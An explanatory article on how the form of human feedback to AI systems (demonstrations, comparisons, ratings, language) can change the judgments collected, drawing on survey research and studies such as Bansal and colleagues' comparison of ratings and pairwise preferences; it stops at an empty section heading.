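# Mode Effects in Human Feedback to AI: How Demonstrations, Comparisons, Ratings and Language Differ

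## Four ways to tell an AI system what is good, and what a mode effect is

Human feedback is the information people give an AI system during training about which behaviour is good or bad. Chatbots depend heavily on it. Developers first train the large language model behind a chatbot only to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of text. The model then writes fluently but often handles specific requests badly, so developers collect human judgments and train it further on those.

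People can give an AI system feedback in four ways. They can write the answer the model should have given, pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or explain in words what is wrong with it. Survey researchers have learned that the way they collect an answer can change it, which is called a mode effect. *Mode Effect or Question Wording?* (De Leeuw, Hox and Scherpenzeel, 2011) cites a study that found more self-reported heavy drinkers in a web survey than in a telephone survey, even after adjusting for the two groups' demographics. If the form of feedback similarly changes how people judge AI systems, that matters to anyone who trains a model on more than one form.

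### The four channels

Suppose someone's job is to judge a chatbot's answers to medical questions. A user has asked whether grapefruit juice is safe with a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and the chatbot has produced two answers. The first is accurate but dense. It goes through the statins one by one, names the enzyme that grapefruit blocks, and leaves readers to find their own drug in the list. The second is only three short, readable sentences, but it makes a small error by including pravastatin among the drugs that grapefruit affects. A patient on pravastatin who believed this answer would give up the juice unnecessarily.

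A *channel* is the form in which a person gives the system evaluative information. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task, which here means writing the reply the chatbot should have given. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of such training, describes the usual way to train on demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning. This method adjusts the model so that the person's text becomes a more probable response to the question the chatbot was asked. The model imitates the whole text, and the data don't show which of its features the person cared about.

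In a *comparison*, the person reads both answers and says which is better; a ranking orders more than two. From many such choices developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. They adjust it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards answers to which the reward model gives high scores. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly.)

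A *rating* is a score for one answer on a fixed scale, say 1 to 7. Ratings can also train a reward model. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) did this by minimizing the squared difference between the predicted reward and the score. Ratings show how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better. Scores of 6 and 2 for the two statin answers indicate a larger difference in quality than scores of 6 and 5. However, people use scales inconsistently. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a drift towards the middle of the scale among raters' systematic biases.

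*Language feedback* is free text or speech, such as a critique, an explanation, an instruction or a stated principle. An example is "Good length, but pravastatin doesn't belong in that list." Language feedback carries far more information than a comparison, which yields a single bit if ties are not allowed. It is also harder to use, because reinforcement learning by default needs numbers or pairwise preferences, as *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) points out. One common solution is to have a model revise the answer in line with the critique and then train on the revision. In another, Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model uses it to produce critiques and preferences, so their words affect the chatbot only through another model's interpretation.

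The channels overlap. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* classifies demonstrations and edits as linguistic feedback, which makes sense if the criterion is that both consist of text. For studying whether people answer differently, it seems better to classify feedback by what the person has to do. Writing a reply about statins is a different task from commenting on someone else's, and deleting one word from the readable answer falls somewhere between the two.

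### Mode effects, selection effects and noise

In survey research, a mode effect occurs when people respond differently to the same question depending on how the survey collects the response (Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues, 2025, *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*). Applied to AI feedback, the term means a systematic difference in answers that comes from the form of feedback, such as a rating or a comparison, when the same person judges the same thing.

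The last condition rules out *selection effects*, which are differences that arise because different people, or different items, ended up in each channel. Suppose pharmacists write the demonstrations, crowd workers make the comparisons, and the demonstrations favour accuracy more. The difference may come from who gave the feedback and have nothing to do with the channel. This set-up is plausible, since Zeng and colleagues describe demonstrations as typically the work of a human expert and preference labels as the work of a human labeller. De Leeuw (2018), in *Mixed-Mode*, warns that what people generally call a mode effect is the net result of selection and measurement together. She also notes that survey designers often want the selection part, since each medium reaches people whom the others miss. Selection could be useful here too, because pharmacists are well qualified to write about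 statins, but it does harm when their expertise is mistaken for a property of demonstrations.

A simple equation keeps the pieces apart. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from the classical model in which an observed label equals a true value plus an error. Their illustration is a person who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours on one occasion and four on another. They go on to divide the error among difficult items, lasting habits of the annotator, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. For the present question the model needs a term for the channel:

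**answer = the person's evaluation + channel effect + random error**

The first term is the person's own evaluation. If someone sincerely thinks that one wrong drug name matters less than being understood, that view belongs in this term and does not count as an error. Collecting more answers reduces random error, because misses in opposite directions cancel out, but the channel effect stays the same size.

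It also matters whether the channel effect is the same for every item. Suppose the person values the dense answer at 5.0 and the readable one at 4.6. If rating adds half a point to both, the scores become 5.5 and 5.1, and the order stays the same. If it adds half a point only to the readable answer, that answer ranks higher, at 5.1 to 5.0. Uniform shifts mostly just change the scale, but shifts that affect some qualities more than others could teach a chatbot the wrong thing.

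Demonstrations and critiques are not numbers, so the equation's sum makes sense only after someone has translated them into a common quantity, such as which of the two statin answers they favour, and the translation can add errors of its own. The equation also assumes that people have an evaluation to begin with. In *Position*, a paper on whether feedback data reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes salient, and sometimes answer with no preference at all. When people construct a preference this way, the first term of the equation is partly a product of the channel. The differences between channels would still be real, but there would be no channel-free answer to correct them towards.

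Before attributing a disagreement to the channel, one needs to know the *noise floor*, which is how much people disagree with themselves when they make the same judgment twice through the same channel. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants compared answers to their own queries, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, which is not much above the 50% expected by chance.

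If we assume for simplicity that every choice independently has the same chance of matching the person's settled preference, 68% agreement implies that this chance is 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So if these people had also *rated* the answers, with about as much noise, and their ratings had agreed with their comparisons 68% of the time, there would be no sign of a mode effect. The estimate could be off by at least ten points either way, since it comes from 75 judgments by ten people, and the amount of disagreement due to noise will differ in other tasks. But a disagreement rate of about 30% between two channels is not, by itself, strong evidence of a mode effect.

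Not all inconsistency is harmless. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Purely random error should not move an average that far in one direction. But this result concerns which annotators stay in the data, so it is not evidence about feedback channels.

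Isolating the effect of the channel requires a matched design, in which the same people judge the same items both ways. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 15 art experts and 150 Chinese paintings. For each category of painting, five experts rated every work from 1 to 5 on five qualities and compared pairs of the same works on those qualities. On an index where 1 means identical rankings, agreement among the experts was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for those built from ratings. The gap persisted when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. Because the people and paintings were the same, selection cannot explain it. However, greater agreement among the experts does not show that comparisons reflect their views more accurately.

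### Medium and response format

In survey research, "mode" strictly means the *medium*, such as telephone, web, paper or face to face. Whether respondents give a score or a ranking is the *response format*, which a researcher can vary within any one medium. By that usage, the difference between rating the statin answers and comparing them on the same screen is a format effect. AI feedback varies in both medium and format. A typed score and a spoken critique differ in both, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes demonstrations in which a person enters the actions directly from those in which a robot observes the person's body movements.

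De Leeuw, Hox and Scherpenzeel separated the effect of the medium from the effect of the question format. They randomly assigned members of a Dutch panel to telephone or web, and about 1,200 people took part by telephone and 4,000 on the web. Everyone answered eight questions on the acceptability of advanced medical technology, using a five-point scale of agreement. Within each medium, some respondents used the scale in one step and others in two. Mean acceptance was 2.93 by telephone and 2.99 on the web; it was 2.93 with the two-step format and 2.98 with the one-step format. The researchers found no interaction, so the effects add up when medium and format change together. This often happens in practice, because telephone surveys tend to use the two-step format. The combined gap would be about 0.11, a little under a quarter of the standard deviation between respondents.

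That is small, but the averages don't show that telephone respondents chose the neutral midpoint 13 percentage points less often than web respondents did. It would also be a mistake to read 0.11 as a forecast for AI feedback.

In a later review, de Leeuw concludes that the risk of measurement effects grows as modes become more different. Scoring an answer and writing one differ more than two versions of an agreement scale do.

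There is direct evidence that format affects labelling. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, a paper that applies survey methods to training data, describe an experiment in which labellers decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. All of them worked on a computer, but some made both decisions on one screen and others on two successive screens. The split version produced higher rates of both labels, and models trained on its data performed better on several metrics.

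Eckman and colleagues also describe how labelling differs from a survey. Survey respondents answer many different questions, mostly about themselves, while labellers answer one kind of question repeatedly about outside objects, often until they decide to stop. The purpose differs too, since a survey estimates what share of a population holds some view, and a labelling project collects examples so that a model can predict labels for new cases. Labelling is most like a survey when the task asks for a personal opinion, such as which of two replies is more helpful.

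The analogy with surveys barely holds for demonstrations. In the account of survey response that Eckman and colleagues use, a person understands the question, searches memory, forms an answer, and fits that answer to the options offered. Someone demonstrating a good reply about statins has no options to fit an answer to. They have to write the reply, so it reflects their knowledge and writing skill as well as their standards. Language feedback at least resembles an open-ended survey question, but demonstration has no close survey counterpart, so survey findings offer little guidance on how large its mode effect might be.

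### What happens when a pipeline pools channels

A pipeline that pools channels treats their answers as interchangeable. Zeng and colleagues make this assumption explicit by modeling both demonstrations and preference labels as human choices that follow from one underlying reward, and they train a reward model on both. Pooling is a sensible way to get more out of expensive data if the channel effect is zero or the same for every answer.

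Suppose instead that the person's comparisons favour the readable statin answer and their ratings favour the dense one. The reward model is fitted to both as if they expressed a single opinion, so its scores are a compromise that depends on how much of each kind of feedback the developer collected. The finished chatbot's balance between accuracy and readability would then depend partly on the developer's annotation budget.

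Experiments with simulated feedback cannot show how often this happens. Metz and colleagues derived all six of their feedback types from one known reward function and then added noise, so their encouraging results for combined feedback apply to a setting without human mode effects. They acknowledge that real feedback types may have their own biases and call for human studies to measure them.

Tomova and colleagues trace mode effects in surveys to how questions appear to the respondent, to haste, and to the presence of an interviewer. Each cause has a plausible counterpart in feedback to AI. The channel may direct *attention* to different qualities. When the statin answers are side by side, the difference in length is obvious, but the pravastatin error is easy to miss unless the person has to write a list of drugs themselves. Channels also differ in the *effort* they demand. A score takes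 a second, while a good critique takes minutes and so leaves more room for *satisficing*, which means giving an answer that is merely good enough. Finally, the channel may affect *self-presentation*. A written critique shows the person's reasoning, and they may stress accuracy because a careful judge is supposed to. This would be a case of *social desirability bias*, in which people shift their answers towards what others would approve of.

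These explanations lead to different predictions. If the difference comes from effort, paying people to take more time should shrink it. If it comes from attention, paying them should help less, since even a careful reader sees only what the task shows them. If it comes from self-presentation, it should depend on who people think will read their answers.

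## What each channel would reveal if people answered perfectly

Attention, effort and self-presentation could each make a person's feedback differ from what they really think. To recognise these effects, we need to know how the channels would differ without them. Even someone who had a settled opinion of every possible reply, never got tired and didn't want to impress anyone would reveal different things by writing a reply than by choosing between two.

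### Feedback as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a widely used mathematical treatment, written with robots in mind, that models all feedback as a choice. The person has a *reward* in mind, a number for how good each possible behaviour of the system would be, and picks the option that roughly maximises it. The developer then infers the reward from the choice.

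To apply this to a channel, one has to specify two things. The *choice set* contains all the options the person could have picked. The *grounding function* translates each option into behaviour, because rewards attach to what the system does and not to, say, a sentence about it. The probability of a choice then rises exponentially with its reward:

**P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over the whole choice set**

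The *rationality parameter* β controls how reliably the person picks good options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person falls short of the best reward by a certain amount on average and is otherwise as random as possible. Someone with a low but positive β therefore makes many mistakes, but not systematic ones, because a better option is always more likely to be chosen than a worse one.

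The table applies this to the four channels and to edits. Most rows follow Metz and colleagues, who wrote their simulated feedback types in this form, and the row on instructions follows Jeon and colleagues.

| Channel | Choice set | What the choice stands for | What it implies if the person makes no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible answer | The answer written | No other answer has a higher reward |
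| Comparison | The two answers shown | The answer picked | The other answer doesn't have a higher reward |
| Edit | Every change to the answer shown | The answer after the change | The original doesn't have a higher reward |
| Rating | The answer shown, paired with each possible score | The answer shown, whatever the score | The reward equals the score |
| Language: a description with a value ("naming a wrong drug is very bad") | Every pairing of features with a value | All answers with those features | Their reward equals the stated value |
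| Language: an instruction ("cover every statin") | Every instruction the person might have given | All answers that comply, each equally likely | No other instruction would give a higher average reward |

Ratings fit the formula poorly because every score stands for the same answer, with the same reward, so the formula alone would make a 1 as likely as a 10. Only a separate rule, that the reward equals the score, connects the two, and that rule is unrealistic. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a better rule, in which the person gives a 6 when the reward, plus some noise, falls between two *cutpoints*. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so moving from 6 to 7 can take a bigger improvement than moving from 4 to 5.

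For language, the choice set includes everything the person could have said but didn't. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot, "Do not go into the water." A robot that stood still would comply, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, a critic who complains only about pravastatin also gives some evidence that the answer's length is fine.

### Three answers and two channels

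If three answers to the statin question have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1, the exponentials of their rewards are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. A person comparing the top two picks the better one with probability 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. If they instead write a demonstration, and could write any of the three, they write the best one with probability 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67.

The person chooses the best answer in 73% of comparisons but gives it in only 67% of demonstrations, even though their preferences are the same in both. The gap comes entirely from the third answer, which the person could give in a demonstration but could not choose in the comparison. Among demonstrations that produced one of the top two answers, 73% gave the best one, the same share as in the comparisons.

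The gap gets much larger if there are ten answers with reward 0 instead of one, as the figure for demonstrations falls to 37%. Real demonstrators have far more than ten ways to write something mediocre. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the choice set for a demonstration may be infinite, which makes the formula hard to apply directly.

The developer also has to guess what is in the choice set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward. Suppose the person can recognise the best answer but doesn't know enough pharmacology to write it. They will write the middle one 73% of the time and the worst one otherwise. A developer who assumes the person could have written all three will infer that the person likes the best answer least.

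Now remove the errors, so that the person always picks the option with the highest reward. The channels still give different information:

- Demonstrations always produce the best answer. They would look the same if the other two swapped places, with rewards of 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1.
- Comparisons of every pair give the full order. They would look the same if the rewards were 0, 1.9 and 2.
- Ratings depend on the scale. On a three-point scale with cutpoints at 0.5 and 2.5, the answers score 1, 2 and 2, so the top two tie.

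The tied scores and the comparison are consistent, since rewards of 0, 1 and 2 account for everything the person did. Someone who saw only the scores and the comparison might think the person had contradicted themselves.

### Comparisons against demonstrations

The three answers suggest that perfect comparisons narrow down the reward more than perfect demonstrations do. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. An optimal demonstration shows that one behaviour is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, which comparisons could also show. But comparisons can also rank two inferior behaviours against each other, and demonstrations may not reveal that ranking. Any reward that fits all the comparisons therefore fits all the demonstrations, but the reverse doesn't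 always hold.

The proof assumes that feedback is unlimited and free of errors, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the person can compare any two behaviours. It also assumes that at least one comparison adds something the demonstrations did not imply. This last assumption is close to assuming that comparisons are strictly better, but it seems mild because it fails only in unusually simple environments.

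The assumption of unlimited feedback matters more in practice. Larian and colleagues also measured how much each channel narrowed the reward in a small grid world when the learner received between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback. Demonstrations narrowed it more at every budget, and comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces onwards. A single demonstration shows the best action at every step along a path, which rules out many rewards at once, while a comparison rules out one region of rewards at a time. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when the learner could request the type of feedback expected to be most informative, with demonstrations best early on and comparisons best later. But Larian and colleagues counted pieces of feedback, not time, and writing a good answer about statins takes much longer than choosing one.

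How much comparisons reveal also depends on which behaviours the person is shown. In a second environment, where the main thing to learn was to avoid lava, randomly chosen pairs of paths seldom differed in whether they touched it, so many comparisons were useless. Comparing chatbot answers would likewise reveal little about the value of medical accuracy if the paired answers seldom differed in it.

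Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add a reason not to treat the result as a general ranking of channels. They show that when actions have uncertain outcomes, even a perfect ordering of the outcomes may not be enough to work out the best action, because deciding whether to take a gamble requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. A demonstration of the best policy avoids this problem because it shows directly what the person would do.

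These differences are visible in what a model learns. Baur and colleagues simulated several kinds of feedback from one reward on a ten-by-ten grid and mapped the reward their model inferred from each kind. With two demonstrations, the model made confident estimates along the expert's path but left much of the grid undetermined. With 256 comparisons, it estimated rewards for more of the grid but sometimes overvalued squares that paths often cross on the way to the goal. With 128 ratings, it reliably found the goal but learned little about the area around it. Metz and colleagues also found that rewards learned from simulated demonstrations and edits correlated less with the true reward than those learned from other kinds of feedback.

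These differences arose without any human judges, so if a reward model trained on demonstrations disagrees with one trained on comparisons, that alone is weak evidence that people judge differently in the two channels.

### Order and strength

The proof by Larian and colleagues allows comparisons across different starting points. For a chatbot, that would mean asking whether a good answer about statins is better than a good birthday message. Developers usually ask only which of two answers to the same question is better. This is *ordinal* feedback, meaning it gives the order of the answers but not how much better one is than the other. *Cardinal* feedback gives both.

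*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that ordinal feedback of this kind cannot always identify the chatbot a person would most want. To see why, suppose chatbots A and B behave identically except on two questions. A answers the statin question correctly while B names a wrong drug, but B writes a charming birthday message while A writes a clumsy one.

Suppose two developers agree on which chatbot does better on each question. A gives the better statin answer, and B writes the better birthday message. But one developer cares more about the drug error and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about the birthday message and prefers B. Their comparisons are identical, so any training algorithm that uses only the comparisons must select the same chatbot for both, which will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers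 would agree on those too.

Under the theorem, no algorithm can succeed for every possible preference, but one could still do well usually. Similarly, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, reports that comparisons cannot identify exactly which answer would benefit a group of people most, but that a chatbot trained on them may still come fairly close.

Standard reward models appear to get around the theorem by inferring how strongly a person prefers an answer from how often they choose it. They typically use the formula above with two options, known as the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 1, a person who picks the better answer 73% of the time must see a gap of 1, and one who picks it 95% of the time a gap of 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this noisy kind reveal the size of differences, whereas error-free comparisons reveal only the order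 of the options. A person who makes mistakes can therefore be more informative than one who doesn't, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how close the options are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the errors following the formula exactly.

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that how often people choose one answer over another shows how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The frequencies are almost equal, so a model that infers importance from frequency would treat the two improvements as equally important. Frequency seems to measure how easy a difference is to judge at least as much as how much it matters. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the frequency can't be observed.

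They propose asking for *willingness to pay*: the most the person would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 such judgments on pairs of chatbot answers from five labellers. The labellers didn't pay anything, and some gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of sums of money. The researchers report that naming an amount lengthened each judgment by only about 6–10%. Only one labeller judged each item used for training, and agreement between labellers on a small separate set was about 67%, so individual amounts are probably quite noisy.

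The most informative test used pairs of models that differed on only three questions, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. The same labellers also compared the answers to each question and stated how much they were willing to pay. Across 401 cases, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on the plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the amounts led to the preferred model 92% of the time and the comparisons 33%. The amounts seem to contain information about trade-offs that the comparisons lack, though the comparisons alone were usually enough to select the preferred model.

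When Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the full dataset, it favoured the better answer about equally often with the willingness-to-pay amounts (52%) and without them (51%). When pairs were weighted by willingness to pay, the figures were 57% and 53%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, training without the amounts did better, at 67% compared with 56%. So the amounts mostly changed which answers the chatbot got right, with better results on the differences people valued more and worse results on style, as one would hope.

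Developers can also ask about the strength of a preference without using money. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes methods in which people move a slider, label how strong each preference is, or sort outputs into tiers and say how far apart the tiers are. Its own method avoids the extra question by estimating strength from data that developers already record about each response.

### Less information or a different judgment

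In a further test, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on willingness to pay and another on plain comparisons, then used both to predict amounts that neither had seen. The model trained on amounts had a 56% smaller squared error. They take this as evidence that comparisons leave out the strength of preferences. That is plausible, but naming a price may also make people think harder about consequences, so that they value accuracy more than they do when picking an answer. Either explanation would make comparisons a poor guide to the amounts, so the difference in error doesn't show which is correct.

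A channel may give less information about the same judgment, or it may bring out a different judgment. Only the second is a mode effect. One can distinguish them by checking whether a single set of rewards would make the person's feedback in both channels likely, given their error rate and how they use the scale. One set did so for the three statin answers above. Two of the answers received the same score even though the comparison separated them, but the two channels did not contradict each other.

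But no single reward fits the person whose comparisons favour the readable answer and whose ratings favour the dense one. If each preference shows up 80% of the time and β = 1, the comparisons imply that the readable answer's reward is 1.4 higher than the dense one's, and the ratings imply that it is 1.4 lower. Uneven cutpoints can't explain this reversal, because they stretch or squeeze the scale without changing the order of two answers. They could account only for a shift that is the same for every answer.

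The shared-reward model cannot represent this. Jeon and colleagues combine channels by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, with the same reward in every term. Each channel may have its own β, but that only allows for different amounts of error. Baur and colleagues likewise assume one shared reward and leave the systematic biases of real people to future work.

If these scores are converted into preferences and combined with an equal number of the comparisons, the model estimates a difference of zero. It would treat a person with two clear and opposite tendencies as indifferent, and collecting more of both kinds of feedback would only increase the confidence of that estimate.

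## How far ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), the best-known study of this question, found that ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers disagreed about 60% of the time, for both human and AI judges. But among human judges, only 14% of pairs were outright contradictions, and people using the same format disagreed with each other about as much as people using different formats did.

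### Where the 60% comes from

Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. In the rating format, a judge saw one answer and scored it from 1 to 7. In the comparison format, a judge saw two answers to the same instruction and picked the better one or called them equal. The guidelines for both formats listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as criteria, and also let judges use their own opinion.

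Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into preferences. If one answer scored 5 and the other 4, the first counted as preferred, and equal scores counted as a tie. A pair was consistent if the direct comparison gave the same result, whether a win for one answer or a tie.

Crowd workers both rated and compared the answers in 500 pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did the same for about 42,000 pairs. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for the crowd workers, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for GPT-4.

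In the human result, thirteen workers gave the ratings and thirteen others made the comparisons, so any mode effect is mixed up with differences between the two groups. Groups that small could easily differ in taste or care, even if workers were assigned at random. Repeating the analysis with different sets of three of the four workers who judged each item barely changed the result (a standard deviation of 1.6 points). But any two such sets share at least two workers, so this check can't rule out a difference between the groups.

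GPT-3.5 gave both ratings and comparisons, but its ties are hard to interpret. Its comparison prompt asked it to choose one of two answers, with no option to call them equal. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the model's choice changed with the order, which happened in 47% of pairs. These ties therefore reflect sensitivity to position, not a judgment that the answers were equally good.

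### Ties and reversals

The table shows how the human labels for the 500 pairs combined.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **First answer rated higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Second answer rated higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The ratings and comparisons agree in 40.6% of pairs (the three diagonal cells). In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The remaining 14.2% are reversals, where the higher-rated answer lost the comparison.

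A tie in one format is weak evidence of a mode effect. In 27.5% of pairs, the ratings tied but the comparison had a winner. A coarse scale can produce this result even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Averaging may have added to these ties, because the labels combine three workers' judgments. In a related analysis, the researchers rounded the average score to a whole number, so averages of 5.6 and 6.4 would both become 6. In another 17.5% of pairs, the ratings differed but the comparison was a tie. A coarse scale explains these less easily, although someone who sees only a slight difference may reasonably call two answers equal.

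Exact matches are also less likely with three possible outcomes than with two. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of ties and wins as these would match 33% of the time, not far below the observed 40.6%. The observed rate corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.11, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

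So the human ratings and comparisons really are only loosely related. The question is whether the format is the reason.

### Disagreement within one format

Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agreed when they all made comparisons. They took the majority choice of three workers and checked it against the choice of a fourth, giving half credit when only one of the two was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same half-credit rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 40.6% plus half of 45%, or about 63%. By this measure, changing the format made no difference at all. (The rule is generous, since unrelated labels would score about 56%.)

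However, the within-format figure measures agreement between three workers and one, while the cross-format figure measures it between two groups of three. A single worker's choice is noisier than a majority choice, so two groups of three who both made comparisons would probably agree more than 62.7% of the time.

We can estimate how much more often two majorities of three workers would agree by ignoring ties and assuming that all pairs are equally hard. An agreement of 62.7% then implies that each worker picks the more popular answer 71% of the time, and that a majority of three picks it 80% of the time. Two such majorities would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. At the other extreme, workers might be unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. A larger group wouldn't raise agreement on either kind of pair, so the figure would stay at about 63%.

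The change of format therefore seems to have lowered agreement by between zero and five points. With 500 pairs, the cross-format figure alone has a margin of error of about three points, and differences between the two groups of workers could also explain some of the gap. These data are consistent with a modest mode effect or none.

Other studies also find a lot of disagreement within the comparison format. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators compared the same pairs of conversations, with "about the same" as an option, and gave matching answers 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.19). This is only slightly higher than the 40.6% agreement between formats. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2025), annotators who compared answers to the same prompt agreed more often, 69–70% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*,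 people who repeated their own comparisons gave the same answer only 68% of the time.

Noise would also explain which pairs were inconsistent, since random mistakes would be most common when two answers are close. When the formats gave opposite winners, the two answers' ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when the formats agreed. Workers making comparisons were also more divided over the inconsistent pairs. Bansal and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that when two answers are close, judges rely on whichever quality they happen to weigh most, which may depend on the format.

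To look for a systematic cause, the researchers asked workers to explain their judgments of answers to 50 instructions. According to their abstract, people rate denser answers higher but favour accuracy when comparing. The paper's first example shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, 15 to 30 words long, that named PersonX and PersonY only once each. One answer was a short question that broke some of these rules. The other, a little story about two people sharing an orange, broke nearly all of them. Raters gave the short question 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2, mostly citing the rules. But two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the story, one because the short question was boring by comparison.

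The example is suggestive, but it is hard to generalise from because the paper's summary describes the reverse. Length doesn't seem to have mattered in either format. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and longer answers did not get higher ratings.

### Scoring both answers side by side

When comparing, a judge sees two answers and chooses one, whereas when rating, a judge sees one answer and scores it. Bansal and colleagues tried a third format in which judges saw both answers together, as in a comparison, but scored each from 1 to 7, as in a rating.

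When people scored each answer while seeing the other, the preferences implied by their scores disagreed with those implied by isolated scores on 58% of 500 pairs. Isolated scores and comparisons disagreed at almost the same rate. If judges made no random errors, this would suggest that seeing the other answer changes people's judgments a great deal, even when they still give scores.

But judges make random errors, and the researchers don't report what happens when people give isolated scores twice. In their data, one worker's score differed from the rounded average of three others' scores by 1.08 points on average. With that much noise, two rounds of isolated scores would often imply different preferences, especially when ties count as mismatches. We therefore can't tell from the 58% figure how much of the disagreement comes from seeing the answers together.

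### Each format favours the model trained on it

Better evidence of a systematic difference comes from two reward models that Bansal and colleagues trained, one on GPT-3.5's ratings and the other on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Judges then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, with ties counting as half a win.

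When people judged by comparison, randomly chosen Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, answers selected by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and answers selected by the comparison-trained one won 45.1%. The comparison-trained model lost its advantage when people judged by rating. Its selections then improved on random answers by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model.

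The researchers use the term *evaluation inconsistency* to mean that evaluating models in one feedback format favours the model trained on that format. They repeated the test with a different reward model, RoBERTa, and with a version of Alpaca that they trained further on the selected answers. The table shows the comparison-trained model's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means the ratings-trained model did better.

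| Training set-up | Judge | Lead when judged by comparison | Lead when judged by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca reward model selects from 64 answers | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| RoBERTa reward model selects from 64 answers | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted to preferences before training | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Further training on the selected answers | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

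Random error alone doesn't readily produce this pattern. If comparisons were just less noisy than ratings, the model trained on them should do better in both columns. The lead instead changes between columns, which suggests that annotators favor different qualities in each format and that the reward models learned to select for them. In the third row, both reward models learned from preferences by the same method, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

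The evidence that ratings and comparisons disagree is much stronger for GPT-3.5 than for people. People's ratings showed no clear preference for either model, since a lead of 0.7 points on 553 instructions is too small to distinguish from zero. Ratings might just be less sensitive than comparisons. GPT-3.5's results do change sign, but GPT-3.5 also supplied all the training labels, so the reward models may have learned its quirks. The last three rows also use the same instructions and much of the same training data, so they are not three independent confirmations.

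A developer choosing between training methods could conclude that training on comparisons makes a better chatbot, when the chatbot scored higher only because the evaluation also used comparisons.

### When the same people rate and compare

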